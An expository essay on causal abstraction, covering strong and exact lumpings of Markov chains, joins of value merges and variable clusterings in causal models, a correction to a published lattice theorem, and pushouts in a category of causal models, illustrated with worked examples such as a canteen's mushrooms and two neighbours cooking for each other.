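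In Kemeny and Snell's example of the weather in the Land of Oz, rain and snow each follow a nice day with probability 1/2. After rain or snow, the same weather continues with probability 1/2, and each of the other two kinds follows with probability 1/4. Rain and snow can therefore merge into "bad weather", because a nice day follows either of them with probability 1/4. Rain and nice weather can't merge into "no snow", because snow follows rain with probability 1/4 but follows a nice day with probability 1/2.

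*A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that one Markov chain may allow several lumpings. Two of these may cross-cut, but their join is also a strong lumping. To see why, let D be a class of the join. D is a union of classes of the first lumping, so the probability of jumping into D is the sum of the probabilities of jumping into those classes. Two states that the first lumping merges agree on every term of this sum, so they have the same probability of jumping into D. The same holds for two states that the second lumping merges, because D is also a union of its classes. A series of such merges connects any two states in the same class of the join, so they too have the same probability of jumping into D. For a causal model, we read "jump" as "cause" and apply the argument to one cause at a time.

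This guarantees that the joined model makes no false predictions, but it may not make any interesting ones either. Romanello and colleagues note that putting all states in a single class always satisfies the condition but is useless. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) give an example where joining two good models produces this single class. They simulate 100 neurons that respond to pictures. A horizontal bar triggers a pulse of joint activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar triggers a 30-hertz rhythm with probability 0.8, independently of the pulse.

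Suppose one researcher models only horizontal bars and pulses, and another only vertical bars and rhythms. Each model is exactly consistent in its probabilities. A picture can have either bar, both or neither, so the overlap graph of the pictures is connected. The same is true of the responses. The only common coarsening of the two models is therefore the trivial one, even though each researcher has discovered a genuine cause.

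### Merging at fixed weights

We could also ask the second researcher whether vertical bars cause pulses. A picture with only a vertical bar never triggers a pulse, while a picture with both bars triggers one with probability 0.8. Chalupka and colleagues refuse to answer, because "show a vertical bar" could mean showing either kind of picture, and the two have different effects. A less strict modeller would average over them. If half of the pictures with a vertical bar also have a horizontal one, the average probability of a pulse is 0.4.

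*Averaged consistency* allows this. The merged values may differ in their effects, and the coarse model uses a weighted average of those effects, with weights that stay the same in all circumstances. For a class C with weights w that sum to one, the coarse prediction is

P(effect | C) = the sum of w(v) × P(effect | do(v)) over all v in C.

Romanello and colleagues give an averaging formula of the same form for Markov chains in continuous time, with weights equal to the long-run share of time the process spends in each state being merged. They warn that in general the result is not even a Markov chain. In Oz, it rains on 40% of days in the long run and is nice on 20%, so the averaged chance of snow after a day without snow is 1/3. But if the day before that was snowy, rain and nice weather are equally likely on the snowless day, and the chance of snow rises to 3/8, so tomorrow's weather depends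 on more than today's merged state.

Two models can each be free of this problem even when their join has it. Suppose a canteen buys its mushrooms from supplier x1 or x2. Each meal contains one mushroom of kind y1, y2 or y3, and only y1 causes a rash (Z=1). The supplier affects the rash only through the kind of mushroom.

| Supplier | y1 | y2 | y3 | Chance of a rash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
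| x2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The kitchen sorts mushrooms by colour. Kinds y1 and y2 are brown and y3 is white. From either supplier, half of the brown mushrooms are y1, so the kitchen's model gives a brown mushroom a rash probability of 1/2 and a white one zero. With supplier x1, 2/3 of the mushrooms are brown, so the predicted rash probability is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. With x2, half are brown, so it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Both predictions are correct, even though one brown kind causes a rash and the other doesn't. The predictions stay correct as long as nobody deliberately picks out a brown mushroom.

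An allergist sorts the same mushrooms into y1, which causes the rash, and the harmless kinds y2 and y3. In this model, the chance of a rash is the share of y1, so the model also gives 1/3 and 1/4.

The kitchen merges y1 with y2, and the allergist merges y2 with y3, so the join puts all three kinds in one class, "mushroom". The supplier affects the rash only through the mushroom, which now has only one value, so the joined model predicts that changing the supplier makes no difference. But switching from x1 to x2 prevents a quarter of the rashes. Whatever fixed weights we choose, the class has a single rash probability, which can't match both correct answers, 1/3 for x1 and 1/4 for x2.

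The proof fails here because the two merges are sound for different reasons. The allergist can merge y2 with y3 because they have the same effect. The kitchen can merge y1 with y2 because they always occur in a one-to-one ratio. Combining the merges also puts y1 together with y3, but their effects differ, and their ratio is one to one from x1 but one to two from x2.

The join would have worked if both offices had relied on the same reason. The proof above shows this for equal effects. For proportions, if y1 and y2 come in a constant proportion and so do y2 and y3, then all three kinds form the same mixture from every supplier, so a fixed average is correct.

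Probability theorists have names for both reasons, but the names can mislead. Crane, Holroyd and Russell (2026), in *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain*, call a lumping *exact* when each class has fixed weights such that a process starting in a class with that class's weights has the right weights within whichever class it enters next. The kitchen's model is an exact lumping in this sense, although it is not exactly consistent. The allergist's is a strong lumping.

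Crane and colleagues also report that if a Markov chain can reach every state from every other and starts in its long-run distribution, merging its states is an exact lumping precisely when it is a strong lumping of the same chain run backwards in time. Exact lumpings of such a chain therefore join as well, because we can join them as strong lumpings of the reversed chain. The canteen example shows that a strong lumping and an exact one need not join. Both belong to the wider family of *weak lumpings*, in which the merged process need only be a Markov chain for a suitable starting distribution. If the canteen uses both suppliers, each original model gives a weak lumping, but the joined one does not, because the chance of a rash after "mushroom" still depends on the supplier.

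### Repairing the joined model

A working model that still records the rash must not imply that the supplier is irrelevant to it. A search procedure from Chalupka and colleagues shows the options. It fixes how finely to describe the effect, then merges two causes exactly when each class of effects is equally likely under both. If the canteen wants to tell a rash from no rash, the procedure separates y1 from y2 and y3, which the kitchen can't do by colour. All the mushrooms can share a class only if rash and no rash do too. To find every valid pair of cause and effect groupings, the procedure tries each way of grouping the effects. There are 15 ways for four outcomes and 115,975 for ten, so the search soon becomes impractical as outcomes are added.

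Merging rash with no rash is one possible repair. Others give up something about the supplier or about the mushroom:

| Repair | What the model keeps | Prediction for a rash |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the suppliers | Whether there is a rash | 7/24, if the canteen uses both suppliers equally often |
| Merge rash with no rash | Which supplier the canteen uses | None |
| Remove the mushroom and draw an arrow from supplier to rash | The supplier and the rash | 1/3 with x1, 1/4 with x2 |

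With the suppliers merged, the model no longer implies that switching suppliers makes no difference, because it cannot represent a switch. It still relies on an average, 7/24, which is wrong once the canteen settles on one supplier. Merging rash with no rash is the only one of the three repairs that keeps the model exactly consistent even when somebody chooses the mushroom, because it leaves the model no outcome to predict.

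Drawing the arrow keeps the most information. The kitchen and the allergist can each work out the same numbers, 1/3 and 1/4, from their own model without knowing the other's. A manager who only wants to choose a supplier loses nothing. But the model can no longer describe replacing the mushroom in a meal, which is the intervention an allergist would most want to make.

Merging the suppliers and merging the outcomes are both further coarsenings of the model with the arrow, but neither is a coarsening of the other, so the table is not a ranking from worst to best. If a definition requires the shared model to keep the original arrows and add none, the offices have to choose between these two mergers. They may instead decide that a gap of 1/12 is too small to matter and accept the faulty model as an approximation.

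### Why researchers average at all

Exact consistency would have avoided the trouble in the canteen, but researchers allow averages because interesting variables rarely satisfy the strict condition. According to Chalupka and colleagues, in almost all systems with a cause and an effect, the condition fails for any pair coarser than the one that keeps all causal information. When a coarser pair does satisfy it, they take this as a strong sign of separate physical mechanisms, like those for the two kinds of bar.

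The usual illustration is total cholesterol, whose two components have opposite effects on the heart. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, put hypothetical numbers on it:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

A treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium leads to a heart disease risk of 10% if it produces high HDL and low LDL, but 80% if it produces low HDL and high LDL. In this example, HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%. From these shares and risks we can calculate that about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, compared with about 48% of the whole population. A medium total therefore seems harmful on average, but a drug that achieves it by raising HDL and lowering LDL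 would cut the risk to 10%.

Spirtes and Scheines discuss how to answer when somebody asks for the effect of a medium total. We could report the whole range of possible effects, put prior probabilities on the underlying values and average, or admit that we can't tell. Reporting just one of the possible effects would be misleading, but they point out that a randomized trial does this. Everyone in the trial gets the same drug, so the results don't show that another drug with the same effect on the total would have led to a different outcome.

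This is a good reason to distrust averages, but the example also shows why banning them would be impractical. When Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that a medium total gives a risk of 0.3 either way, the total predicts heart disease exactly. But in their example HDL also affects another disease, which 90% of people with high HDL have and only 20% of people with low HDL, so a medium total is still ambiguous for that disease. Whether a merge is exact depends on which effects the model records, and adding one more outcome can make an exact merge inexact.

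The change of numbers also conflicts with *faithfulness*, an assumption that many methods for finding causes in data rely on. It holds that variables are independent only where the causal graph requires it, never because the numbers happen to cancel. For the total to predict heart disease exactly, HDL and LDL must add no information about heart disease once the total is known, but the graph does not require this. Spirtes and Scheines therefore modify the assumption to allow such cases.

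### What the definitions permit

Published definitions differ on which merged values they allow, and we can compare them using the canteen example. Suppose the manager can choose the supplier but nobody can choose the mushroom. The exact transformations of Rubenstein and colleagues then allow the kitchen's brown class, because the kitchen's probabilities are correct for the mushrooms the suppliers actually deliver.

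The brown class fails under Beckers and Halpern's stricter rule, which must hold for every distribution of the background factors. Under one such distribution, supplier x1 always delivers y1 and x2 always delivers y2. The mushroom is then brown either way, but it always causes a rash if it comes from x1 and never if it comes from x2. A model in which the rash depends only on colour cannot reproduce this. Both definitions reject the single class "mushroom" if the rash depends only on that class, but accept it once the model has an arrow from supplier to rash.

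If somebody *can* choose the mushroom, the brown class is a problem under either definition. Serving y1 and serving y2 both seem to translate to "serve a brown mushroom", but one always causes a rash and the other never does.

Xia and Bareinboim change what a coarse intervention means. In their *projected abstractions*, setting a variable to a coarse value means choosing at random among the detailed values merged into it, with probabilities that may depend on the variable's causes. In their example, two insurance companies offer three plans. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans x1 and x3 and 0.1 under x2. A data scientist merges x1 and x2 as "cheap". A cheap plan from the more reputable company is x1 in 80% of cases, so a claim succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For the other company, the shares are reversed and the probability is 0.26.

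The company thus affects the claim even after we fix the plan as "cheap", although in the detailed model it does so only through the plan. Xia and Bareinboim therefore add arrows whenever a variable merges values with different effects, one from each of its direct causes to each of its direct effects, and use further rules for hidden common causes. In the canteen, this adds an arrow from the supplier to the rash, which gives the same predictions about suppliers as removing the mushroom.

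They prove that their procedure works for any grouping of variables and values, and that the resulting model gives correct answers to every coarse question, including questions about what would have happened otherwise. So any two models that merge values of the same variables have a joined model that predicts correctly in this sense, even if both relied on averages.

Whether a merged value predicts the effect of an intervention correctly depends on the weights given to the detailed values it combines. Xia and Bareinboim base the weights on how often each detailed value occurs given its causes, but they acknowledge that other weights are possible and give different coarse models. Their weights suit a customer who asks for a cheap plan and takes whatever the company usually hands out. For a customer who reads the contracts and insists on x1, the chance is 0.9 with either company, but a model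 that records the plan only as "cheap" gives 0.74 or 0.26, depending on the company.

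## Grouping variables when the two models divide the system differently

The ward and the registry used the same variables but merged different values. Models can also differ in their variables. One may have separate variables for what a patient cooks and how the patient feels, while another has a single variable, "the patient", whose value is a dish together with a state of health. Such a variable is a cluster, and a model's clusters partition the variables just as its food classes partitioned the foods.

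We find the join of two partitions of the variables as before, by linking clusters that share a variable and merging each connected group. Joining the value merges of two exactly consistent models always gave a causal model, but joining two clusterings sometimes does not.

### A loop that nobody put there

In a causal model, arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Clustering the variables produces a *quotient graph*, which has an arrow from one cluster to another whenever some variable in the first directly affects some variable in the second. It omits arrows within a cluster. A clustering is *valid*, or admissible, if its quotient graph has no directed cycle, meaning no path along the arrows that leaves a cluster and returns to it. Cycles are excluded because we compute a model's predictions by running its mechanisms in causal order, and clusters on a cycle have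 no such order.

Madaleno, Misra and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Causal DAG Models*, illustrate the condition with the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of arrows without a cycle.) Grouping 3 with 4 is valid and gives 1 → 2 → {3,4}. Grouping 2 with 4 without 3 is invalid, because 2 → 3 leads out of the cluster and 3 → 4 leads back in. Every cluster in a valid clustering of a chain must therefore consist of consecutive variables. We can split this chain or not at each of its three arrows, so 8 of the 15 partitions of its variables are valid.

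Now suppose that two neighbours, Ines and Omar, cook dinner for each other. Let a be the dish Ines cooks, b Omar's health afterwards, c the dish Omar cooks, and d Ines's health afterwards. The only arrows are a → b and c → d. Ines's doctor treats everything about Ines as one variable and leaves the rest alone, so her clusters are {a,d}, {b} and {c}, and her diagram is

c → {a,d} → b.

Omar's doctor does the same for his own patient, with the clusters {b,c}, {a} and {d}, and draws

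a → {b,c} → d.

Both clusterings are valid. Their join is {a,d}, {b,c}. It contains a cycle, because a → b gives an arrow from Ines to Omar and c → d gives an arrow from Omar to Ines. The only coarser partition puts all four variables in one cluster, so that is the only valid clustering the doctors share.

There is no causal cycle among the neighbours' variables, since Omar's health has no influence on what he cooks. The cycle comes entirely from the grouping. With only two arrows, a cycle between groups has to use both, which happens only if a is grouped with d, b is grouped with c, and the two pairs are kept apart. The other 14 partitions of the four variables are all valid, but the join of the two doctors' clusterings is the invalid one. Three variables are too few for the problem to arise, because two cross-cutting clusterings of three variables always join into one cluster.

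*GO-Based Clustering for Learning Cluster-Level Causal Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026) points out that a clustering's validity depends on the arrows between the detailed variables, which researchers usually don't know. The doctors are better off because each already has a valid diagram. If Ines's doctor hears that her colleague keeps b and c together, she can merge them in her own diagram and see the loop. Any detailed arrow missing from her diagram lies inside one of her clusters, so it would also lie inside a joined cluster and couldn't affect whether the merge creates a loop.

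### Merging whatever lies on a loop

The doctors can repair an invalid join by merging some of its clusters. Two clusters belong to the same *strongly connected component* if we can get from each to the other by following arrows. The repair merges the clusters in each component into one, so a cluster alone in its component stays as it is. As Madaleno, Pereira and Markham note, an algorithm Tarjan published in 1972 finds the components quickly, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

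The result is valid because no cycle can pass through more than one of the merged clusters. If one did, we could travel from any cluster on the cycle to any other, so those clusters would already have been in the same component.

The repair gives the finest valid clustering that the two doctors' models share. Any valid clustering V that they share is coarser than the join, so each of its clusters is a union of joined clusters. If two joined clusters P and Q reach each other, V must merge them, because if they were in different clusters, the route from P to Q and back would form a cycle in V. V therefore merges every pair that the repair merges. Madaleno, Pereira and Markham prove the corresponding fact for systems whose variables already form loops, and the same proof works when the starting points are the clusters of a join.

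For Ines and Omar the repair gives one cluster, but only because they are the whole system. Add two more variables. The stock at the market, m, affects what Ines cooks, and Ines's health affects whether she goes to work the next day, e. The arrows are now m → a → b and c → d → e. The join consists of {m}, {a,d}, {b,c} and {e}. Only the middle two lie on a loop, so the repaired model is

m → {a,b,c,d} → e.

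### The theorem and its correction

A *lattice* is an ordered set in which every two members have a join and a meet. The partitions of a set form a lattice. A *sublattice* is a subset of a lattice that contains the join and meet of any two of its members, as computed in the larger lattice.

The January 2026 version of *Coarsening Causal DAG Models* states in Theorem 3 that the valid clusterings of any DAG form a sublattice of the partition lattice. Ines's and Omar's clusterings are a counterexample, because both are valid but their ordinary join is not. The valid clusterings still form a lattice, but its join is the repaired one, which skips over invalid partitions.

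The published proof goes wrong only in its last sentence. Madaleno, Misra and Markham show that the meet of two valid clusterings is valid, and correctly deduce that a lattice exists. They then conclude that it is a sublattice because its members are partitions ordered by refinement. This makes it an ordered subset, but such a subset can still be missing some joins. Their example is a chain of four variables, where the theorem is true because valid clusters in a chain are unbroken runs, and joining two divisions into runs gives another division into runs. The error does not affect their method for learning clusters from data, which starts with one cluster and splits it step by step, so it never takes a join.

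Madaleno, Pereira and Markham state the result correctly in their own 2026 paper. The meet of two valid clusterings is the same as in the partition lattice, but their join "may differ from the join in the full partition lattice". They credit this result to Proposition 24 of another 2026 paper, by Gaetano Tedesco and Markham, who is an author of all three papers.

If neither model has a cycle, their meet has none either. The clusters of the meet are the overlaps U ∩ V of a cluster U from one model with a cluster V from the other. Suppose the meet had a cycle. In the first model, each step of that cycle either stays inside a cluster or follows an arrow. The cycle ends where it began and the first model has no cycles, so every step must stay inside one cluster U. For the same reason, every step stays inside one cluster V of the second model. The whole cycle therefore lies inside U ∩ V, which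 is a single cluster of the meet, but a cycle must pass through at least two.

### How experiments produce such clusters

Experiments can lead to the same clusters as the doctors' habit of lumping everything about one person together, so that habit need not be arbitrary. Madaleno, Misra and Markham study what they call the *interventional coarsening*, which groups two variables when exactly the same experiments affect both. This clustering is always valid because the arrows between clusters cannot form a cycle. An experiment that affects a variable also affects everything downstream of it, so the list of experiments affecting a variable can only grow or stay the same along an arrow. Around a cycle, the lists would all have to be equal, so the variables would already share a cluster.

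Suppose two neighbours, Ines and Omar, cook for each other and nibble their own ingredients while they cook. Ines's groceries r affect the meal a she makes, which affects Omar's health b. Omar's groceries s affect the meal c he makes, which affects Ines's health d. Because of the nibbling, each neighbour's groceries also affect their own health directly, so the arrows are r → a → b, s → c → d, r → d and s → b. One clinic runs experiments on Ines's groceries and Omar's health (r and b), and another on Omar's groceries and Ines's health (s and d).

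| Variable | Clinic 1's experiments that affect it | Clinic 2's experiments that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| r, Ines's groceries | r | none |
| a, Ines's dish | r | none |
| d, Ines's health | r | s and d |
| s, Omar's groceries | none | s |
| c, Omar's dish | none | s |
| b, Omar's health | r and b | s |

Clinic 1 finds the clusters {r,a,d}, {s,c} and {b}. Clinic 2 finds {s,c,b}, {r,a} and {d}. The join is {r,a,d}, {s,c,b}, with one cluster for Ines and one for Omar, and a → b and c → d again create a loop between them. Neither clinic made a mistake, and each merged only variables it couldn't separate with its own experiments, yet the only valid clustering they share puts all the variables in one cluster. A clinic that ran all four experiments would find {r,a}, {s,c}, {b} and {d}, which is the meet of the two clusterings. In general, two variables share a cluster after the experiments are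 pooled exactly when they shared one in both clinics.

Errors in the data can also make two clusterings cross-cut. Madaleno, Misra and Markham tested their method on a laboratory light tunnel with 20 variables, in which experimenters change the colour of the light and the angles of two polarising filters. Pooling the experiments by type gave four clusters, and treating each experiment separately gave eight. The pooled clusters should be coarser than the separate ones. But the pooled run wrongly grouped the reading of the first filter's angle with the light sensors behind the filters, while the separate run grouped it with the angle itself, so the two clusterings cross-cut. Because of this one variable, their join has three clusters instead of the four that correct data would have given. The join has no loop to repair, but one of its clusters contains both the filter angles and the light readings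 that depend on them, so it no longer separates that cause from its effect.

### What one large cluster keeps and what it loses

Clustering by itself merges no states, so the single cluster {a,b,c,d} differs from the trivial coarsening, which has only one state. If each dish is one of the six foods f1 to f6 and each person's health takes one of the values y1 to y4, the cluster is one variable with 6 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 576 values, one for every state of the detailed model.

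Grouping the variables discards interventions. In the detailed model we can set each of the four variables or leave it alone, which gives 7 × 5 × 7 × 5 = 1,225 interventions, counting "do nothing". Each doctor's model has 875, because a doctor must set both variables of a cluster or neither. The single-cluster model has 577, because we must set all four variables or none. "Ines cooks f4" has no translation in this last model, because it doesn't fix the cluster's value.

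Before the repair, the doctors' models had more acts in common than this. An act that both models can describe sets both of Ines's variables or neither, and both of Omar's or neither, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 acts. The repair removes the 48 that set both of one neighbour's variables and neither of the other's. Apart from "do nothing", these are the only shared acts whose outcome depends on how one neighbour affects the other, because the others set all four variables and leave nothing to predict. *GO-Based Clustering for Learning Cluster-Level Causal Gene Regulatory Networks* describes the same extreme for genes, where putting every variable in one cluster gives a graph with one node and no arrows.

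A large cluster in the middle of a bigger model does less harm, but its arrows give less information. The diagram m → {a,b,c,d} → e has a route from the market to Ines's going to work, even though the market acts only on Omar's health, through Ines's dish. Someone with the cluster's full mechanism can work out that the market doesn't affect whether Ines goes to work, but someone with only the diagram can't rule it out. Madaleno, Misra and Markham prove that every probability distribution that fits the detailed graph also fits a valid clustered one. The clustered diagram can therefore suggest a relationship that doesn't exist, but it never implies that two things are independent when the detailed diagram allows them to be related.

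Sometimes the inner arrows were not worth much to begin with. Madaleno, Pereira and Markham take up an example by Lacerda and colleagues with a genuine feedback loop. Leaving out the random noise that each variable also receives, the equations are

X2 = 1.2 X1 − 0.3 X4, X3 = 2 X2, X4 = −X3, X5 = 3 X2.

The loop runs X2 → X3 → X4 → X2. Of the 52 partitions of the five variables only four are valid, and the finest is {X1}, {X2,X3,X4}, {X5}. A second system, with the loop running the other way, generates exactly the same data when nobody intervenes. Solving the first three equations for the other variable in the loop gives its weights:

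X4 = 4 X1 − 3.33 X2, X3 = −X4, X2 = 0.5 X3.

Interventions inside the loop have different effects in the two systems. Forcing X3 up by one unit raises X2 by 0.3 and X5 by 0.9 in the original system, but by 0.5 and 1.5 in the reversed one. Madaleno, Pereira and Markham therefore exclude interventions that set a single variable inside a loop and allow those that set the whole cluster. Once X2, X3 and X4 are all fixed, X5 equals 3 X2 plus noise in both systems. If the modeller can assume that the loop settles down, the inner arrows can be identified again. A disturbance shrinks to 0.6 of its size on each trip round the original loop but grows to 1.67 times its size on each trip round the reversed one, so the assumption rules out the reversed system.

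### Keeping the cycle instead

Since the repair discards the acts that mattered most, we might prefer to leave the loop in. This works for Ines and Omar if we know the mechanisms. If we set Ines's dish to f4 and her health to y1, the mechanism for Omar makes him die and leaves his own cooking unchanged. The calculation is not circular, because each person's health depends on the other's cooking and neither person's cooking depends on anything in the model.

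The clustered diagram and records of what happened are not enough to determine the effect of setting everything about Ines, because two systems can share both and still give different answers. If a different pair of neighbours each chose a dish according to how the other was feeling, the arrows would be b → a and d → c. The clustered diagram would be the same as before, with Ines and Omar each pointing at the other, and the records could be the same too. But setting everything about Ines would change Omar's cooking and not his health, whereas in the original case it changes his health and not his cooking. The diagram used by Ines's doctor, c → {a,d} → b, shows that {a,d} affects Omar's health and not the reverse. If no hidden factor affects both {a,d} and b, the effect on Omar's health is how often each outcome occurs in the records for a given value of {a,d}.

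*Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Devijver and colleagues, 2025) keeps the cycles. Usually, a clustered diagram stands for every acyclic detailed graph that has the same relations between clusters, and clusterings that create a cycle are ruled out. The paper drops that restriction and gives a *causal calculus*, a set of rules for deriving the effect of an intervention from data without carrying it out, that works with any clustering. The rules can give an answer only where all the graphs the diagram stands for agree. So the doctors must choose between a valid diagram that can't express "change Ines and leave Omar alone" and a cyclic one that can express it but may not determine the result.

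### Variables that do not line up

So far, both models have grouped the same underlying variables, and each coarse variable has depended only on its own cluster, as Beckers and Halpern's *constructive abstraction* requires. Two descriptions of one system don't have to be related this way.

Suppose a device has two settings, A and B, each 0 or 1, and a lamp W that is lit (W = 1) when A is 1. Model 1 has the variables A, B and W, with W = A. Model 2 replaces A with S = A xor B, which is 1 if the two settings differ and 0 if they agree. Since A = S xor B, Model 2 has W = S xor B. Every state of one model matches exactly one state of the other, so neither has lost any information.

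Now start with A = 1 and B = 0 and set B to 1. An intervention leaves the other mechanisms alone, but the two models have different others to leave alone:

| | A | B | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After setting B = 1 in Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After setting B = 1 in Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model 1 holds A fixed and the lamp stays on. Model 2 holds S fixed, which forces A to change, and the lamp goes out.

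If A and B behave like two independent fair coins, then so do S and B, so both models fit the records equally well and observation alone can't show which is right. That depends on how the device is built. If it stores A and B, overwriting B leaves A unchanged, and Model 1 is right. If it stores S and B and computes A when needed, Model 2 is right. Both can be right only if "set B" refers to two different physical acts, such as flipping one switch and flipping two switches that are tied together.

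The two models still don't match if the translation of acts is derived from the map on states, as Beckers and Halpern do. The states of Model 1 with B = 1 correspond exactly to the states of Model 2 with B = 1, so their rule pairs "set B to 1" with "set B to 1", and the two-route test fails. The map also isn't constructive, because S and B both depend on B, so the clusters would have to overlap.

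Setting A and B together is the same act as setting S and B together. If both modellers cluster their two settings into one variable P with four values, they both arrive at P → W and predict the lamp correctly from it. They can then merge the values of P that light the lamp into one value and those that don't into another, and still predict the lamp correctly. The clustered model can no longer represent setting B on its own, which is appropriate because the modellers disagreed about that act.

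### Particles and fields

John Wentworth raised a physical version of the problem in a forum review of Beckers and Halpern, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. One standard description of a fluid records each particle's position and momentum. The other, the field description, divides space into small regions and records the mass and momentum in each. Wentworth treats the two as carrying the same information, which is right if we don't need to tell identical particles apart. But their causal structures are very different. Any particle may collide with any other, depending on their positions, so the particle description needs potential arrows between all of them. In the field description, each region affects only its neighbours.

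An engineer's model of flow in a pipe, with one pressure and velocity for each stretch, groups regions neatly but not particles, because the particles in each stretch keep changing. Wentworth offered this as a reason to doubt Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that, apart from minor technical conditions, every abstraction that allows all interventions on the coarse model is constructive. He later withdrew the example in a comment, after finding that the fluid model doesn't meet their definition of an abstraction of the particle model.

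His comment doesn't explain why, but one obstacle is clear. Suppose 100 particles occupy ten regions, with ten in each. In the field description, we can set the first region's count to 15 and leave the other nine as they are, for a total of 105. Rearranging the 100 particles can't produce this, because moving five into the first region takes five from the others. As with A and S, the two descriptions describe the same states but differ in what counts as changing one thing.

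In place of the fluid, Wentworth proposed a system that scrambles its variables, and asked readers to look for holes in the proposal. In a simple version with two patients, a laboratory tests one blood sample from each, but somebody may have swapped the labels on the tubes. The detailed model records the readings of tube 1 and tube 2 and whether the labels were swapped. The coarse model records a reading for each patient. Computing either patient's reading requires knowing whether there was a swap, so both coarse variables depend on the same detailed variable, and the obvious map is not constructive. Setting one patient's reading in the detailed model means settling whether the labels are swapped and then setting the right tube.

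Suppose the laboratory now keeps only the readings by tube, the clinic keeps only the readings by patient, and neither records the swap. Each reading is positive or negative. If exactly one is positive, a positive in tube 1 could belong to either patient, so the overlap graph connects all the mixed cases. Two positives by tube are always two positives by patient, and the same holds for negatives. The laboratory and the clinic therefore share a single variable, the number of positive readings, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Both can describe making the two readings positive, which sets that number to 2. Setting one tube's reading to positive has no counterpart in the shared model, because the number could then be 1 or 2. The same is true of setting one patient's reading.

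## Whether a finest common coarsening exists, and when it is a pushout

The laboratory and the clinic share the number of positive readings, and any other model they share is a coarsening of that number. If the kitchen and the allergist cannot add an arrow to their graph, they have only two rival repairs to choose between. Whether two models have a single finest common coarsening depends largely on what the modellers accept as a model and as an abstraction map. Category theory gives a compact way to state those choices.

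### Arrows between models

A *category* is a collection of objects with arrows between them that meets three conditions, which Rischel and Weichwald (2021) list in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*. An arrow from A to B followed by one from B to C must combine into an arrow from A to C, the grouping must not matter when we combine several arrows, and every object must have an arrow to itself that changes nothing. Vector spaces with linear functions form a category. So do causal models with abstraction maps, because simplifying a faithful simplification gives another faithful simplification. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* builds a category of this kind, with arrows from finer models to coarser ones.

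Suppose τ₁ maps a detailed model L onto Model 1, and τ₂ maps it onto Model 2. A common coarsening is then a model C with an arrow α from Model 1 and an arrow β from Model 2 such that

α(τ₁(s)) = β(τ₂(s)) for every state s of L.

A *pushout* is a common coarsening P that has exactly one compatible arrow u to every common coarsening C. The arrow u is compatible if going from Model 1 to P and then along u to C gives the same result as going straight from Model 1 to C, and the same holds for Model 2.

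"Exactly one" means that such an arrow exists and is unique. Its existence makes C a further coarsening of P. Its uniqueness is automatic when abstraction maps are surjective, because every state of P comes from some state of Model 1, and α already determines where that state goes in C. Because the arrow is unique, a pair has at most one pushout, up to renaming. If P and P′ were both pushouts, there would be exactly one such arrow each way, and following one and then the other would have to change nothing.

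A lattice join requires only an order. We could call A finer than B whenever some abstraction map runs from A to B. In that order, the model of the weather (dry or wet) and the model of the loaf (fresh or stale) are each finer than the other, so their join has two values. Their pushout, however, is the trivial model, because any weather can occur with any loaf. The results differ because the pushout depends on which maps are used, and the order records only whether a map exists.

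For partitions of a single set, the finest common coarsening (the join) is also the pushout, because at most one map between two partitions sends the class of each element to the class of the same element. Each connected component of the overlap graph gives one class of the join.

### One pair of models, several pushouts

A pushout is defined for the pair of maps τ₁ and τ₂, not for the pair of models. Suppose a machine has a switch and a warning lamp. Ann's model has one variable, the switch, which is on or off, and Bob's has one variable, the lamp, which is lit or dark. If the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on, and nobody can change the lamp alone, the machine has two possible states. The states of the two models then correspond one to one, and the pushout is a single variable with two values.

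Now suppose a mechanic can unscrew the bulb or connect it to a battery, so that all four combinations of switch and lamp are possible. The overlap graph is then connected, and Ann and Bob share only the trivial model, although neither of their own models has changed. Unscrewing the bulb is enough, because it makes "switch on, lamp dark" possible, and that combination links the two matching pairs.

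If the machine is wired so that the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is off, the pushout still has two values, but it matches "on" with "dark".

### When the join is a pushout

Suppose that Models 1 and 2 are exactly consistent, that each merges values of the same variables one variable at a time, and that interventions can produce every combination of values. By the chain argument for safe and unsafe foods, the join J of their classes is then exactly consistent too, so J is a common coarsening. To show that J is the pushout, we must find an arrow from J to every other common coarsening C.

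Each model determines the state of C, so that state is constant on each component of the overlap graph. Each component is one state of J. Let u send each state of J to the state of C that α and β assign to the component's members. The function u is surjective because α is, and no other function from the states of J to the states of C agrees with α and β.

We still have to check that u respects interventions. Write τ_J and τ_C for the maps from the detailed model to J and to C, so that u(τ_J(s)) = τ_C(s) for every detailed state s. To keep the notation short, let all the models use the same background factors, and let b be one setting of them. Take an act j in J that has a translation c in C. Choose a detailed act i that translates to j, which we can do by picking one detailed value from each class that j sets. Then

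u(J(b, j)) = u(τ_J(L(b, i))) = τ_C(L(b, i)) = C(b, c).

The first step holds because J is an abstraction of L, the second by the definition of u, and the third because C is an abstraction of L. The choice of i does not affect c, because the translation of an act depends only on the states it allows, and every i that translates to j allows the same states of J.

The same steps work for probabilistic mechanisms, with probability distributions in place of single results. The second half of the proof uses only one property of J, that it passes the two-route test. This half also doesn't depend on how C is built, so C may cluster variables as well as merge values. Therefore, whenever the join of two models passes the test, it is their pushout, even if it passes for some reason other than exact consistency.

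The ward and the registry are a small example of this. A shared model that merges values one variable at a time can either merge safe and unsafe food or keep them apart, and can do the same with "well" and "not well", which gives four candidates. The candidate that merges all the foods but keeps the outcomes apart fails, because "serve food" would then have no definite effect. The other three pass, and J has an arrow to each of them.

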